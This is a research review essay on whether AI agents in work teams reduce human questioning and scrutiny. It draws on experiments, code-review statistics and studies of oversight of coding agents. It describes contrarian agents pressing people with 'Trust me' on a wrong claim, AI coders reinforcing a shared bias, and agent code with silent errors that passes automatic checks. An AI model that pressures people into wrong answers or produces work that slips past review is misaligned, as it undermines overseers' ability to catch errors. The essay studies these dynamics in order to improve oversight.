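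The software then normalises the counts so that long discussions don't dominate short ones, usually by dividing each group's counts by the square root of the sum of their squares. Counts of 2, 1 and 1 become .82, .41 and .41, and so do counts of 6, 3 and 3 from a discussion three times as long. This is sensible for comparing styles of discussion, but it removes information that matters for oversight, because a team that asked thirty questions can look exactly like one that asked three.

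Each group is now a list of ten numbers, too many to plot on a page, so the next step is to project the lists onto two axes. Singular value decomposition, a common choice, finds the directions in which the groups vary most. Yan and colleagues instead chose their first axis by mean rotation, which finds the direction that best separates the experimental conditions. Such an axis would show some separation even in random data, so a significance test on it is too lenient. For the social modes, the two axes together accounted for 57% of the variation between groups, so the plot omits the other 43%.

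Finally, researchers draw the codes as dots and the links between them as lines, with thicker lines for stronger links. To compare two conditions, they subtract one average network from the other and colour each line according to which condition had the stronger link. The method also works when a person talks only to an AI agent. Jin, Yang and colleagues (*The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing*, 2025) used it to compare 79 medical and nursing students' conversations with two kinds of writing assistant, one that waited for prompts and one that took the initiative by asking questions.

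A link means only that two kinds of talk were near each other. A challenge may have nothing to do with the new idea in the same window, and a reply that comes after the window ends creates no link. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Conversation Threads in Collaborative Learning* (2025) reports that connected turns in its 12 transcripts had an average of 1.28 other turns between them, but the longest gap was 13. A window of four would catch the typical reply but miss the late ones. In an office channel, where an objection may arrive the next morning, many more replies could fall outside the window.

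### Adding direction

Standard epistemic network analysis also ignores which code came first within the window. Suppose one analyst objects to matching by name and then says "fine, whatever", while the other says "fine", thinks about it and then objects. Both sequences produce the same link between challenge and quick consensus, although the first analyst gave up and the second reopened the question.

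Ordered network analysis distinguishes them by giving every link a direction. Five codes then have 25 possible links instead of ten, because each pair can be linked in either direction and each code can also follow itself. On the diagram, a larger dot means a code tends to repeat. In the balance-scale study, Anindho and colleagues used a window of two reported feelings, then repeated the analysis with three and four and got much the same network. The same check would be useful in studies of workplace chat, because a conversation that people keep leaving and coming back to has no obvious correct window.

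### Measuring talk without a codebook

Group Communication Analysis uses software instead of human coders. The software estimates how similar each message is in meaning to earlier ones and tracks those similarities over time. Choi and colleagues used this method to compare AI and human teammates on six measures.

Participation is how much a person contributes, whatever the content. Internal cohesion is how closely someone's messages resemble their own earlier ones. Overall responsivity is the tendency to respond to what teammates have said, and social impact is the tendency to get responses from them. Newness is how much a person adds new information rather than repeating what has already been said. Communication density is how concisely they convey information.

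These measures take little computation, even for thousands of messages, and high internal cohesion with low newness describes a repetitive teammate well. But none of them identifies a question or a challenge. "The deleted rows were duplicates" and "the deleted rows were not duplicates" are about the same thing in nearly the same words, so a measure based on similarity of meaning may treat an objection much like an endorsement. Social impact could show that the analysts respond to the agent, but someone would have to read the messages to find out whether they agree with it.

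### Language models as coders

Language models now make it practical to code every message instead of a sample. Earlier automatic coders had to be trained on many human-coded examples, but a language model can start from the codebook. *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT* cites earlier work in which ChatGPT coded talk from collaborative tasks about as accurately as human raters, but raises the possibility that accuracy differs between groups of speakers.

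Matching human raters is a modest standard when the raters agree only moderately with each other. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts rated conversations for conflict resolution and project management, and their agreement reached kappas of only .45 to .64 even after several rounds of training. A language model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. A model's measured agreement can also depend on which human it is compared with. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), three people rated how clearly users stated their goals when prompting an AI. A model's kappa was .74 with one rater but only .46 and .44 with the other two.

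Some codes are much harder to apply than others. Requests are easy to identify because they often end in a question mark. Human coders reached an agreement of .96 on them in Yan and colleagues' data, and .88 on a similar code in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Conversation Threads in Collaborative Learning*. Working out why someone is asking is harder. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2026), two coders labelling educational conversations needed long discussions to distinguish confused students from frustrated ones who just wanted the answer. They eventually reached .70 on the set of codes that included this distinction, their lowest score.

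When people judge a whole discussion, they also seem to find conflict easier to rate than other qualities of teamwork. In *CLARA* (2026), human raters scored ten discussions on seven aspects of collaboration. Their agreement, measured with a statistic similar to kappa, was .73 for conflict but close to zero for how compatible the members were. A language model ranked the discussions by conflict in much the same order as the humans (correlation .77).

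Nepal and colleagues tested four models against the turns on which both human coders had agreed. All four did well on most codes, but their scores varied most on identifying individual challenges, where Claude Sonnet 5 scored .85, Grok 4.5 .39, Gemini Flash .32 and GPT-5.6 Luna Pro .20. Luna Pro was good enough for ten of the study's twelve measures, so a researcher who had picked it on its overall record would have got the challenges badly wrong.

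Even the model's score of .85 should be read with caution. The test left out every turn on which the human coders disagreed, and those were presumably the hard ones, so the score doesn't show that the model codes challenges better than people do. Given a human kappa of .34 and agreement on 93 of 100 turns, the coders can also have agreed on only two or three actual challenges, so one more or one fewer correct answer would have changed the model's score considerably.

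Having several models code the same turns provides some protection. Nepal and colleagues had two models label all the conversations and found good agreement on the ten measures that both were qualified to code. Challenge was not one of those measures, so its count depends on one model. *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (2026) points out that when models discuss their disagreements, they can converge too readily and reinforce a shared bias, because language models typically share much of their architecture and training data. Its AI coders also tended to use soft, appreciative language when they reconsidered a code. If two of them settle on "quick consensus" for a politely worded objection, their agreement will look like reliability, and only a person who rereads the message will find the challenge they missed.

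## What happens to questioning when an AI joins the team

The argument's first premise is that an AI agent lowers confusion and disagreement. If it does, people in mixed teams should also question and challenge less than people in all-human teams. A direct test would give the same role to an agent in some teams and a person in others, then count the requests and challenges each received. None of the studies below ran this exact test or measured confusion. Some researchers measured only how much people talked and in what style, while others coded challenges but pooled the AI's messages with everyone else's.

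### How much people say

Choi and colleagues compared 37 teams of three students with 37 teams of two students and an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each team had 20 minutes to rank 15 salvaged items by their value for survival, either on the moon or in a winter wilderness. People with an AI teammate sent an average of 17.2 messages each, compared with 21.5 in the all-human teams, but the difference could be due to chance (p = .08). Messages in both groups averaged eight or nine words.

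The agent sent 23 messages per session, averaging 31 words each, for a total of roughly 700 words, while its two human teammates together wrote fewer than 300. (The paper's table lists the 31-word average under the human teammates, but the text and the significance tests only make sense if it belongs to the agent.) The agent also repeated itself more than people did. Two analysts who share a chat with an agent like this may still speak up regularly, but the agent will write most of the text in the chat.

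An AI agent can join a chat without dominating it. In the survival-ranking study by Yan and colleagues, the hidden agent ran on the newer GPT-5. It checked the chat about every 25 seconds, posted a message half the time, and never posted more than three in a row. People sent a median of 10 messages in all-human groups, 12 alongside a supportive agent, and 11 alongside a contrarian one, but these differences were not significant either.

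Teams did talk less in a very different setting. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) had teams of three steer a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality, with each member controlling one kind of movement. In 12 of the 22 teams, the researchers introduced the third member, "Alice", as an advanced AI agent. Alice was really a human expert, so the study shows how people behave when they believe they have an AI teammate. Teams with Alice spoke less often and more briefly than the ten without her, and they got through fewer rings.

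Qin and colleagues' results give little support to their suggestions that the reduced talk contributed to the worse flying and that the drop in talk was tied to harder trials. The all-human teams outperformed the others just as clearly in the trials where the rules banned all speech. The all-human teams talked for longer at every level of difficulty, and the difference was no clearer on hard trials (p = .043) than on easy ones (p = .018). The researchers ran the all-human teams first and recruited new people for the teams with Alice, so the two sets of teams may have differed in other ways too.

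People who flew with Alice also moved their own controls far more than people in all-human teams, even though Alice was no more active than a human third member. Their pupils were wider, a sign of arousal. Qin and colleagues think the participants were compensating for shortcomings they saw in Alice. The teams with Alice were quieter, but they were not working more smoothly. Their frequent silent adjustments suggest they were not complacent, and they may have been watching Alice quite closely.

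### What people ask the agent for

People can also send as many messages as before but use them for different things. Choi and colleagues found in their transcripts that people recognised the agent by its flat tone and long messages, and increasingly treated it as a "secretary". They asked it to go over the list again, put it in numerical order or remind them what was left. They also asked it to confirm their judgements, such as whether an item was important.

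A coder would record all of these as requests, so the team might look inquisitive, but few such questions would expose a mistake. If the analysts ask their agent how many duplicates it deleted, it will correctly answer 1,400. To find a mistake, they need to ask how it decided that two rows were duplicates.

Choi and colleagues conclude, mainly from reading the transcripts, that people reasoned less for themselves and deferred more to the agent. When they used a program to count different kinds of words, they found no difference in analytic language between people with and without an AI teammate. People with an AI teammate did use more social words (12.6% of their words, compared with 9.6%). They also report more politeness and more talk about communication in the mixed teams, but neither difference was significant (p = .22 and p = .17). The tests on word use treated roughly 2,650 messages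 as independent, although many came from the same people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

Some requests to an AI may broaden a team's thinking. Choi and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Bienefeld and colleagues on "speaking up", the usual term in medicine for voicing a concern to colleagues. In simulated clinical cases, medical teams that drew more on an AI agent's information also generated more creative hypotheses. A team with several possible explanations has more to compare an agent's suggestion with. But the finding is a correlation, and teams with more ideas may have had more to look up.

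An agent can also take over the work in which people would have noticed a problem. The United Nations University summarises field experiments in which people made ads with either another person or a GPT-4o agent. People working with an agent submitted 60% more ads each. The agents did much of the direct editing, while people guided the process. Evaluators rated the text of these ads 0.32 points higher than the text of the human teams' ads, but rated the images 0.13 points lower.

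People can find errors by editing, just as the analysts would have noticed the second David Smith if they had merged the lists by hand. If an agent does the editing, scrutiny could fall even if people talk to each other the same way as before. The lower image ratings would fit this explanation, although the agents may just have been worse at images than at text.

### How readily people agree

In short tasks with strangers, human teammates may provide little of the friction that people worry an AI agent would remove. Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human–AI Collaboration*, gave 97 groups of three ten minutes to invent the plot of a science-fiction film. Thirty groups were all human. Each of the others included a hidden GPT-5 agent instructed to be either supportive or contrarian.

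Jin and colleagues coded 2,879 messages and looked for sequences of moves, which had to occur in order but could have other messages between them. In 97% of the all-human groups, someone proposed an idea, someone elaborated on an idea, and someone agreed. Only 13% had a sequence of an idea, a challenge and a proposal that combined several ideas. The figures for groups with a supportive agent were 97% and 12%. This kind of friction was already rare in all-human groups, so the supportive agent removed hardly any of it.

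It did make the discussion smoother in other ways. The sequence of an idea, then agreement, then a combined proposal appeared in 45% of supportive groups but only 20% of all-human ones. Supportive groups also returned to new ideas more readily after a digression and were less likely to drift off topic after agreeing. But a film plot has no errors to catch, so nobody in these groups had much reason to object.

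People may even agree less readily with an agent they know is an AI than with one another. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 17 teams of undergraduates over five weekly sessions with Alex Ivy, an agent that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Students used markedly fewer words of assent, less social language and fewer exclamation marks when replying to Alex than when replying to their human teammates. Nixon and colleagues compare these replies to processing content and contrast them with the friendlier exchanges between students.

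Of these studies, this one comes closest to comparing how the same people respond to an agent and to a colleague, and its result counts against the idea that people accept whatever an agent tells them. But fewer words such as "yes" do not necessarily mean more challenges. In nine of the teams, Alex's job was to ask what-if questions, and "yes" is seldom a natural answer to those. A student who ignored Alex's point and changed the subject would also score low on assent. The study had no all-human teams, so it cannot show whether Alex's presence changed how much the students agreed with each other.

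### Who makes the challenges

Yan and colleagues coded the kinds of talk that the first premise concerns. In their epistemic networks, groups with a contrarian agent had much stronger links between new ideas and challenges than all-human groups did, and somewhat stronger links between quick consensus and challenges. Groups with a supportive agent had stronger links between requests and integration.

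These links include the agent's own messages, which made up about a third of the conversation in mixed groups. A contrarian agent that disputes every second idea will create a strong link between ideas and challenges even if its human teammates never dispute anything. To find out how people reacted, we would need the number of challenges that people made in each condition, but the paper gives only totals for all speakers across all 92 groups: 562 requests, 611 cases of quick consensus and 582 challenges. So it cannot show whether people with an AI teammate asked less or agreed faster.

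Jin and colleagues' analysis has the same limitation. They calculated how likely one kind of message was to follow another. A challenge was 26 percentage points more likely to immediately follow a new idea in contrarian groups than in supportive ones. Disputes also lasted longer. After one challenge, contrarian groups were 18 points more likely than all-human groups to continue with another, and 17 points less likely to return to a new idea.

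Jin and colleagues say that the AI agents made most of the challenges, but their profiles of individual speakers do not establish this. In the "hard challengers" profile, all seven speakers were AI agents, and 45% of their messages were challenges. In the "constructive challengers" profile, 42 of the 51 speakers were people, and 16% of the group's messages were challenges. Nearly half of the agents fell into the same default profile as most of the people. Some people clearly disagreed, but the profiles don't show whether they disagreed with the agent or with each other.

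### Disagreement and accuracy

In Yan and colleagues' study, participants ranked the twelve survival items again on their own after the discussion. The researchers added up how far each item was from its place in an expert ranking, so 0 is a perfect score and 72 is the worst possible. Before the discussion, people averaged 46, close to the average of about 48 for a random order, so they began with very little idea of the right answer.

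Afterwards, the average error was 43 in all-human groups, 37 in groups with a supportive agent and 33 in groups with a contrarian one. When the researchers adjusted for people's starting scores and how they had talked, the error was still about 10 points lower in the contrarian groups than in the all-human groups. It was about 4 points lower in the supportive groups, a borderline result (p = .06).

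Yan and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the disagreement. The agents may also have had more information than the people did. The exercise dates from at least 1987 and its expert ranking is in print, so GPT-5's training data could well have included it. More information alone doesn't explain why the contrarian agents helped more, since both kinds of agent had the same information, but a blunt agent may be better at getting its teammates to accept its ranking.

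In the paper's example of the contrarian style, the agent insists that a cigarette lighter without fluid "doesn't work" and ends with "Trust me". But the experts ranked that lighter first because its spark can start a fire. If the contrarian agents improved rankings by wearing people down, they helped because they were mostly right, and people would have done worse with an agent that was mostly wrong.

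Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, report a larger experiment with 905 people and the same two types of agent. It added a film plot and an ethical dilemma to the survival ranking. Raters scored the chats for how well the groups shared ideas, engaged with each other and reached a synthesis. Compared with all-human discussions, those with one supportive agent scored 0.59 standard deviations higher and those with one contrarian agent 0.86 lower. In the survival task, however, people with one contrarian teammate improved 0.88 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups. Neither type of agent made a reliable difference to performance in the other two tasks.

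The two papers seem to share participants, so this is probably not independent confirmation. Both report 60 people per type of agent for the survival task, with the same recruitment service and much the same procedure. The ratings are still a reason to be careful about judging oversight by how good a discussion looks. A contrarian agent made discussions look worse, but in the one task with a correct answer, it left people closer to that answer.

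### The findings side by side

| Study | Teams | AI teammate | How talk differed | Questions and challenges coded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 37 all-human, 37 mixed | GPT-4, friendly | No reliable change in people's message counts; more social words | No |
| Yan and colleagues | 28 all-human, 64 mixed | Hidden GPT-5, supportive or contrarian | No reliable change in people's message counts; ideas and challenges more closely linked in contrarian groups | Yes, including the agent's own |
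| Jin and colleagues | 30 all-human, 67 mixed | Hidden GPT-5, supportive or contrarian | Idea–challenge–combination sequence equally rare in supportive and all-human groups, more common in contrarian ones | Yes, including the agent's own |
| Nixon and colleagues | 17 mixed | Gemini 2.5 Flash, supportive or challenging | Less assent in replies to the agent than in replies to people | No |
| Qin and colleagues | 10 all-human, 12 with a supposed AI | Human expert posing as an AI | Less frequent and shorter speech | No |

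*How people's talk differed in five studies of mixed teams.*

The findings differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. Choi and colleagues found that people used more social language in mixed teams than in all-human teams. Nixon and colleagues found that people used less social language when replying to the agent than when replying to people in the same team. Both findings can be true if people are brisk with an agent and chatty with each other.

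Whether people know a teammate is an AI also matters. Fewer than a third of the participants in the two hidden-agent studies recognised the AI, so the studies show how people respond to a supportive or contrarian teammate whom they mostly take for a person. They are good evidence about the effect of a teammate's manner, but weaker evidence about an office agent that everyone knows is software.

### What "smoother" has meant, and how far manner decides it

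"Smoother" covers several changes that don't always occur together. In Choi and colleagues' teams, the agent kept the list, set priorities and pushed for agreement. In the advertising experiments, people did less hands-on editing. In Jin and colleagues' supportive groups, the discussion stayed on topic and kept producing ideas. All of these changes could reduce procedural friction, but none of the studies has shown that people challenge claims less because an agent has joined them.

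Much depends on the agent's instructions. Yan and colleagues, and Jin and colleagues, gave their two types of agent the same model, task knowledge and posting schedule, and varied only their manner. This difference led one set of groups to build on ideas and the other to argue about them. So the first premise cannot hold for AI agents in general, because a contrarian agent adds disagreement. It might still hold for typical office agents if companies instruct them, much as Choi and colleagues did, to be empathetic, friendly and responsive to the tone of others.

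A blunt manner also has drawbacks. In the film-plot study, people with a contrarian AI teammate reported less satisfaction and less psychological safety, meaning they felt less comfortable taking risks such as admitting a mistake or asking a naive question. Their plots were no more creative. A supportive agent made no difference to psychological safety compared with an all-human group. If a contrarian agent makes people afraid to look foolish, it might raise plenty of challenges itself while discouraging people from raising their own. The study's ten-minute chats were too short to show whether this happens.

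Challenges can also be gentle. In Nixon and colleagues' study, the challenging version of Alex asked what-if questions when a team agreed too quickly, and it was not supposed to lecture or give final answers. Students rated it more helpful than the supportive version in every session. Some students who had the supportive version called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". The hidden contrarian agents got nearly the opposite reaction, and the challenging Alex's gentler manner may explain the difference. But the students also knew that Alex was an AI, and the supportive version had less to offer because it could not propose solutions or evaluate ideas.

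Teams with the supportive Alex at first rated their collaboration, including how well they addressed disagreements, lower than the other teams did, but by the last session, weeks later, they rated it higher. Nixon and colleagues suggest that the agent may gradually have helped, or that the students may have bonded over an agent they found useless. The teams that rated Alex least helpful did improve the most. Most of the other experiments had people work with an agent for a single session of 10 or 20 minutes, which would have shown only the beginning of such a change.

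## Why fewer questions can be a good sign

None of the studies of mixed teams showed that people challenge claims less once an agent joins. If future studies do show this, it could still be a good sign, because colleagues who work well together have less to ask each other, and checking work that is almost always right wastes time. Research on military and aviation crews supports the idea that good teams ask less, and simple arithmetic shows when a check stops being worth the effort.

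### Answers that arrive before the question

Practised teams rely heavily on implicit coordination, which Entin and Serfaty defined in 1999 as anticipating the information and resources that teammates will need. In explicit coordination, people wait for a request. If an analyst knows that her colleague always needs postcodes for a mailing, she includes them when she sends the list, so her colleague doesn't need to ask and neither of them is interrupted.

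Serfaty and Kleinman (1990), in *Adaption processes in team decisionmaking and coordination*, proposed that teams shift from explicit to implicit coordination as their workload rises. Exchanging information takes time and attention, which MacMillan, Entin and Serfaty (2004) discuss as communication overhead, and a busy team has little of either. *Implicit Coordination Strategies for Effective Team Communication* (Butchibabu and three colleagues, 2016) reviews evidence that, under time pressure, teams that switched to implicit coordination worked faster than teams that kept making requests. Entin and Serfaty also found that, under heavy workload, more implicit coordination went with fewer errors. If those teams had gone quiet through inattention, they should have made more errors. On the podcast MINDWorks, the engineering professor Nancy Cooke likewise describes good teams that talked less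 than poor ones because their members knew each other's roles and mentioned only what was important.

Researchers measure this habit with the anticipation ratio:

anticipation ratio = information offered ÷ information requested

Suppose that in their first month together the analysts send 12 messages that volunteer information and 8 that request it, for a ratio of 1.5. A year later they still volunteer 12 but make only 3 requests, and the ratio is 4. If the 12 messages now cover what the analysts used to ask about, nobody is missing anything. (Butchibabu's team divides all messages by requests instead. But they also take a value above 1 to mean that people offer more than they ask for, which only works with the formula above, because a total can't be smaller than one of its parts.)

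In their own experiment, 13 teams of four searched virtual rooms for coloured blocks and delivered them to a drop zone. Players couldn't speak to each other or see where their teammates were, so they sent messages from a menu. On the two harder kinds of task, the five fastest teams had higher anticipation ratios than the five slowest. But the fastest teams also volunteered information at a higher rate, so they weren't quieter. Requests were rare in all the teams, at roughly one for every ten volunteered messages. The players were also competing on speed. When someone delivered the wrong colour, the program moved the block to another room, which made the mistake hard to miss, whereas the analysts got no such signal from the customer list.

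An agent can also raise the ratio by itself. If the analysts still make 8 requests a month but their agent adds 18 progress updates to their 12 messages, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 3.75, even if none of the updates mentions how the agent matched the rows.

Anticipation only works if people are right about the task and about each other. Butchibabu and colleagues warn that their results might have differed for teams that had not practised together or did not share an understanding of the task. The analysts may have thought it obvious that the agent would compare addresses, but it matched only names. They would have been just as quiet if it had compared addresses, so only testing what they knew could have distinguished the two cases.

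Long practice may also make a team less flexible. In *Team coordination dynamics*, teams returned for a second session with either the same members or new ones, and the researchers disrupted the task in unexpected ways. The teams with new members adapted better. An agent that suddenly fails in an unfamiliar way would be roughly this kind of disruption.

High-performing teams need little negotiation over what to do and when, but they still explain their decisions. *Analysis of Team Communications in “Human-in-the-Loop” Experiments* (Hutchins, Hocevar and Kemple, 1999) lists both behaviours among those that earlier researchers had found in such teams. In flight-simulator research by Orasanu, captains of the better crews considered more options, gave more explanations and sounded more warnings. A team can therefore stop asking who is doing what and still discuss its reasons. The analysts, however,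 never heard the reason for deleting a row.

### When a check is worth its cost

Even if nobody on the team can anticipate an agent's errors, it isn't sensible to question everything. A check is worth making when

error probability × chance of catching the error × loss avoided > cost of checking

Suppose that leaving out the 300 customers costs the retailer $1,200. Redoing the merge by hand takes an analyst four hours at $50 an hour, or $200, and has an 80% chance of exposing the error if there is one. If the agent botches 30% of merges, redoing each one saves an average of .30 × .80 × $1,200 = $288, which is more than the $200 it costs. If a better agent botches only 5%, the average saving drops to $48, so the analysts should stop redoing merges. A researcher counting their questions would see a decline in scrutiny, but the retailer would be better off.

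A quicker check may still be worthwhile, though. Since 300 of the 1,400 deleted rows belonged to other people, a random sample of ten deleted rows has about a 91% chance of including at least one of those 300. Comparing the ten with the rows the agent kept might take five minutes.

| Check | Cost | Chance of catching the error | Worth it if the error probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the row total | $1 | 0% | Never worth it |
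| Compare ten deleted rows with the rows kept | $4 | 90% | 0.4% |
| Redo the merge by hand | $200 | 80% | 21% |

*Three ways to check the merged list, with invented costs and a loss of $1,200.*

The analysts looked only at the total, which could not have revealed this error however carefully they checked it. As the agent improves, they should stop redoing the merge long before they stop checking the sample.

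Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors That It's Erasing Any Productivity*, reports on an article by Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering, about the "verification burden", which she describes as the mental effort of regaining authority over partly delegated work while staying responsible for the result. People usually know when they have finished making something, but it is harder to know when to stop checking, because they don't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what form it might take.

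Analysts can use the formula to decide when to stop checking for an error they have thought of. Even with the agent that botches 30% of merges, finding ten clean rows lowers the probability of a botched merge to about 4%, and redoing the merge is then worth only about $39. The formula helps much less with errors nobody has thought of, because nobody knows how likely they are or what would reveal them. Whether AI is more trouble than it's worth, as Wilkins concludes, depends on how much time it saves as well as how much checking it requires.

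People can also badly misjudge the error probability. An agent that botches one merge in twenty has a 36% chance of completing twenty in a row without a mistake, and an analyst who has watched it do so may decide that it never fails. Unnoticed errors make this worse because the analyst counts those merges as good ones. A team that stops checking also stops learning how often the agent is wrong, so its estimate may stay too low even when the files get harder. Occasional random checks are useful even if all they do is help the team estimate the error rate.

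### What developers choose to inspect

Developers who use coding agents seem to follow a rough version of this rule. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 such developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at the same technology company as the researchers. Developers reviewed an agent's work closely when it changed old code with many connected parts, and one reported reading and approving every line. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. A mistake in a prototype does little harm, so lighter review there roughly fits the rule.

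They also did a lot of their oversight before the code was finished. They restricted what the agent could do, drafted plans with it and split tasks into pieces small enough to test. One developer described asking the agent during planning why it needed two classes (building blocks of a program). Counting only the questions about finished code would miss all of this. If the analysts had told their agent to match on both name and date of birth, they would have had less reason to ask about matching afterwards.

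Their shortcuts for reviewing finished code are less reassuring. Some developers assumed that the agent had done what its plan described, or that code must be correct if it passed the tests. Some skimmed the output for anything odd, and some trusted the agent when it used a library they didn't know. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations, not laziness. The rule can even justify trusting the agent with an unfamiliar library, because the developer would check slowly and probably find nothing. But that doesn't make the code any more likely to be right, and a colleague who knows the library might find the problem in minutes.

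Some evidence also suggests that more back-and-forth helps. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 developers use a coding agent on 33 real software issues. The developers resolved about half of the issues, and they succeeded more often when they worked in steps and iterated on the agent's output than when they handed over a whole issue at once. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far behind current models, so the advantage of working in steps may have shrunk since.

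### Twice the output and no more reverts

A much larger study of software development offers stronger support for the rival reading. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

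The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, also fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, so by this measure the code got no worse even though people questioned it less.

But developers can revert an error only if someone notices it. Suppose 2% of changes are faulty and developers notice half of them, so they revert 1% of all changes. If the faulty share doubles to 4% and they notice only a quarter, they still revert 1%. He and colleagues caution that reverts miss defects, incidents and problems with maintaining the code, and they claim only to have found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality. They also estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer made 1.4 times as many reverts as before and 1.8 times as many pull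 requests overall, so the number of reverts rose even though they made up a smaller share of the total.

Automated reviewers also took over much of the checking, covering about 19% of pull requests at first and 84% by the end. The revert rate may therefore have stayed steady because these reviewers caught what people used to catch, so it doesn't show that checking was unnecessary.

Reviewers at other organisations are commenting less too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on pull requests in early 2024, and 46% as many on pull requests with no detected AI use. Since comments fell on both, greater trust in AI-written code is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

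Reviewers may ask fewer questions simply because they have too much to read. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. This fits the economic argument, because busy people have to give up more to make time for checking. But a team that checks less because its agent has improved has fewer errors to worry about, while an overloaded team just lets more of them through.

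### Approving more and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people directly supervise an agent, using millions of interactions, including sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The news site The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code work without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and intervene when something goes wrong.

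This is close to the rival reading's prediction that people give less attention to routine steps and more to apparent problems. But the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% doesn't establish that experienced users stop more mistakes overall. An interruption doesn't necessarily catch an error, and new users have less need to interrupt because they can refuse an action when the agent asks for approval. Anthropic also notes that manual approval is the default setting, so some people may just be adjusting the product to their preferences as they get to know it.

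People also need a reason to interrupt. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched agents work. They relied on cues such as an unusually long run, but a silent error may not make a run longer.

### Telling efficient silence from neglect

Researchers could test whether a quiet team is efficient or neglectful by giving it, without warning, a mix of sound agent work and work containing known silent errors of a kind it used to ask about. The team is efficient if it catches the serious errors as often as it did when it asked more questions, and neglectful if it now misses them. Missing a few trivial errors would not count against it, because a team that sensibly weighs the effort of checking against the harm an error could do will let some of those through. The team's confidence can't replace this test, since people can feel sure of their checks and still miss errors. None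 of the studies in this section included such a test.

A weaker sign is that the questions come back when the risk goes up. If the analysts stopped asking about the monthly merge because it had become reliable, they should start again when a list arrives from a new supplier, or when the mailing is a safety recall instead of a catalogue. If they send the recall after only a glance at the row total, they have probably stopped weighing the risk.

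## Where errors slip past people who are checking

The third premise, that questions and challenges catch errors, leaves out several steps. Someone has to examine the right part of the work, understand what they see, tell whoever needs to know and get the work changed.

### Noticing, saying and correcting

Team error recovery is how a team catches and repairs its members' mistakes. Sasou and Reason (1999) divided it into detecting an error, pointing it out to others and correcting it.

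People sometimes notice an error and keep quiet. *Collective Failure* (Bell and Kozlowski, 2011) describes a Southwest Airlines jet that approached Burbank too fast and too steeply in 2000 and overran the runway. The first officer knew the approach was wrong but didn't mention it because he believed the captain was already correcting it. In another case from the paper, a medical student saw someone insert a catheter into a child without the usual sterile preparation. She was new to the unit and assumed the staff there did things differently. Three days later the child had an infection. Both observers relied on an assumption they could have tested with one question, which is the kind of case the third premise covers.

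A warning can also come too late. In *The Team-Based Operation of Safety-Critical Programmable Systems*, Johnson describes a ferry that touched bottom as it left a Scottish port. The chief officer warned the master that the ship was turning too slowly, and the master immediately ordered more helm, but there was no longer time. The chief officer had been watching the radar and the electronic chart throughout, but the master hadn't told him the plan, so he couldn't tell early enough that the ship was departing from it. An analyst who doesn't know how the agent was supposed to match rows has the same difficulty.

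*Modeling and Quantification of Team Performance in Human Reliability Analysis* (Joe and Boring, 2014) reports that risk models for nuclear plants typically count success at the level of the crew. If one operator makes a mistake and another corrects it, the crew has succeeded. By that standard, a team of people and AI agents does equally well whether a person or an agent catches the error. Joe and Boring also list ways an error can get past a whole crew. Members may all draw the same wrong conclusion from the information they have, or they may draw different conclusions and never resolve the discrepancy.

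### What 36 programmers did with silent errors

Dissanayake and colleagues tested whether people notice and correct errors by planting some in a coding agent's work. Their 36 participants, most of whom rated their Python skills as intermediate, each completed six short programming tasks in two rounds of three. The agent wrote its code straight into the file, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own inputs or ask the agent about it. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a silent error and one that failed visibly. Each solution had to pass automatic checks before participants could hand it over. The solutions with silent errors passed these checks, which the researchers had told participants covered only basic functions.

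One task was much like merging the customer lists. The agent had to turn check-in scans into an attendance list for each class, removing duplicate scans. The faulty version treated a scan as a duplicate if the same person had already been scanned, even in a different class, so people who attended two classes were missing from one of the lists. Only 3 of the 12 participants who received this version fixed it.

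Across all tasks, participants fixed the silent error in 28 of 71 usable cases, or 39%. The researchers also coded participants' messages and tests to see how far each case got.

| Stage reached | Cases (of 71) | What it could mean for the customer list |
|---|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 | Look at the row total |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | Examine how the agent handled duplicates |
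| Produced evidence that could reveal the error | 35 | Compare deleted rows with the rows kept, including addresses |
| Recognised the error | 30 | Realise that the two David Smiths are different people |
| Fixed it | 26 | Change the matching rule and restore the 300 customers |

*How far participants got with silent errors. They fixed two more by other routes, which makes 28.*

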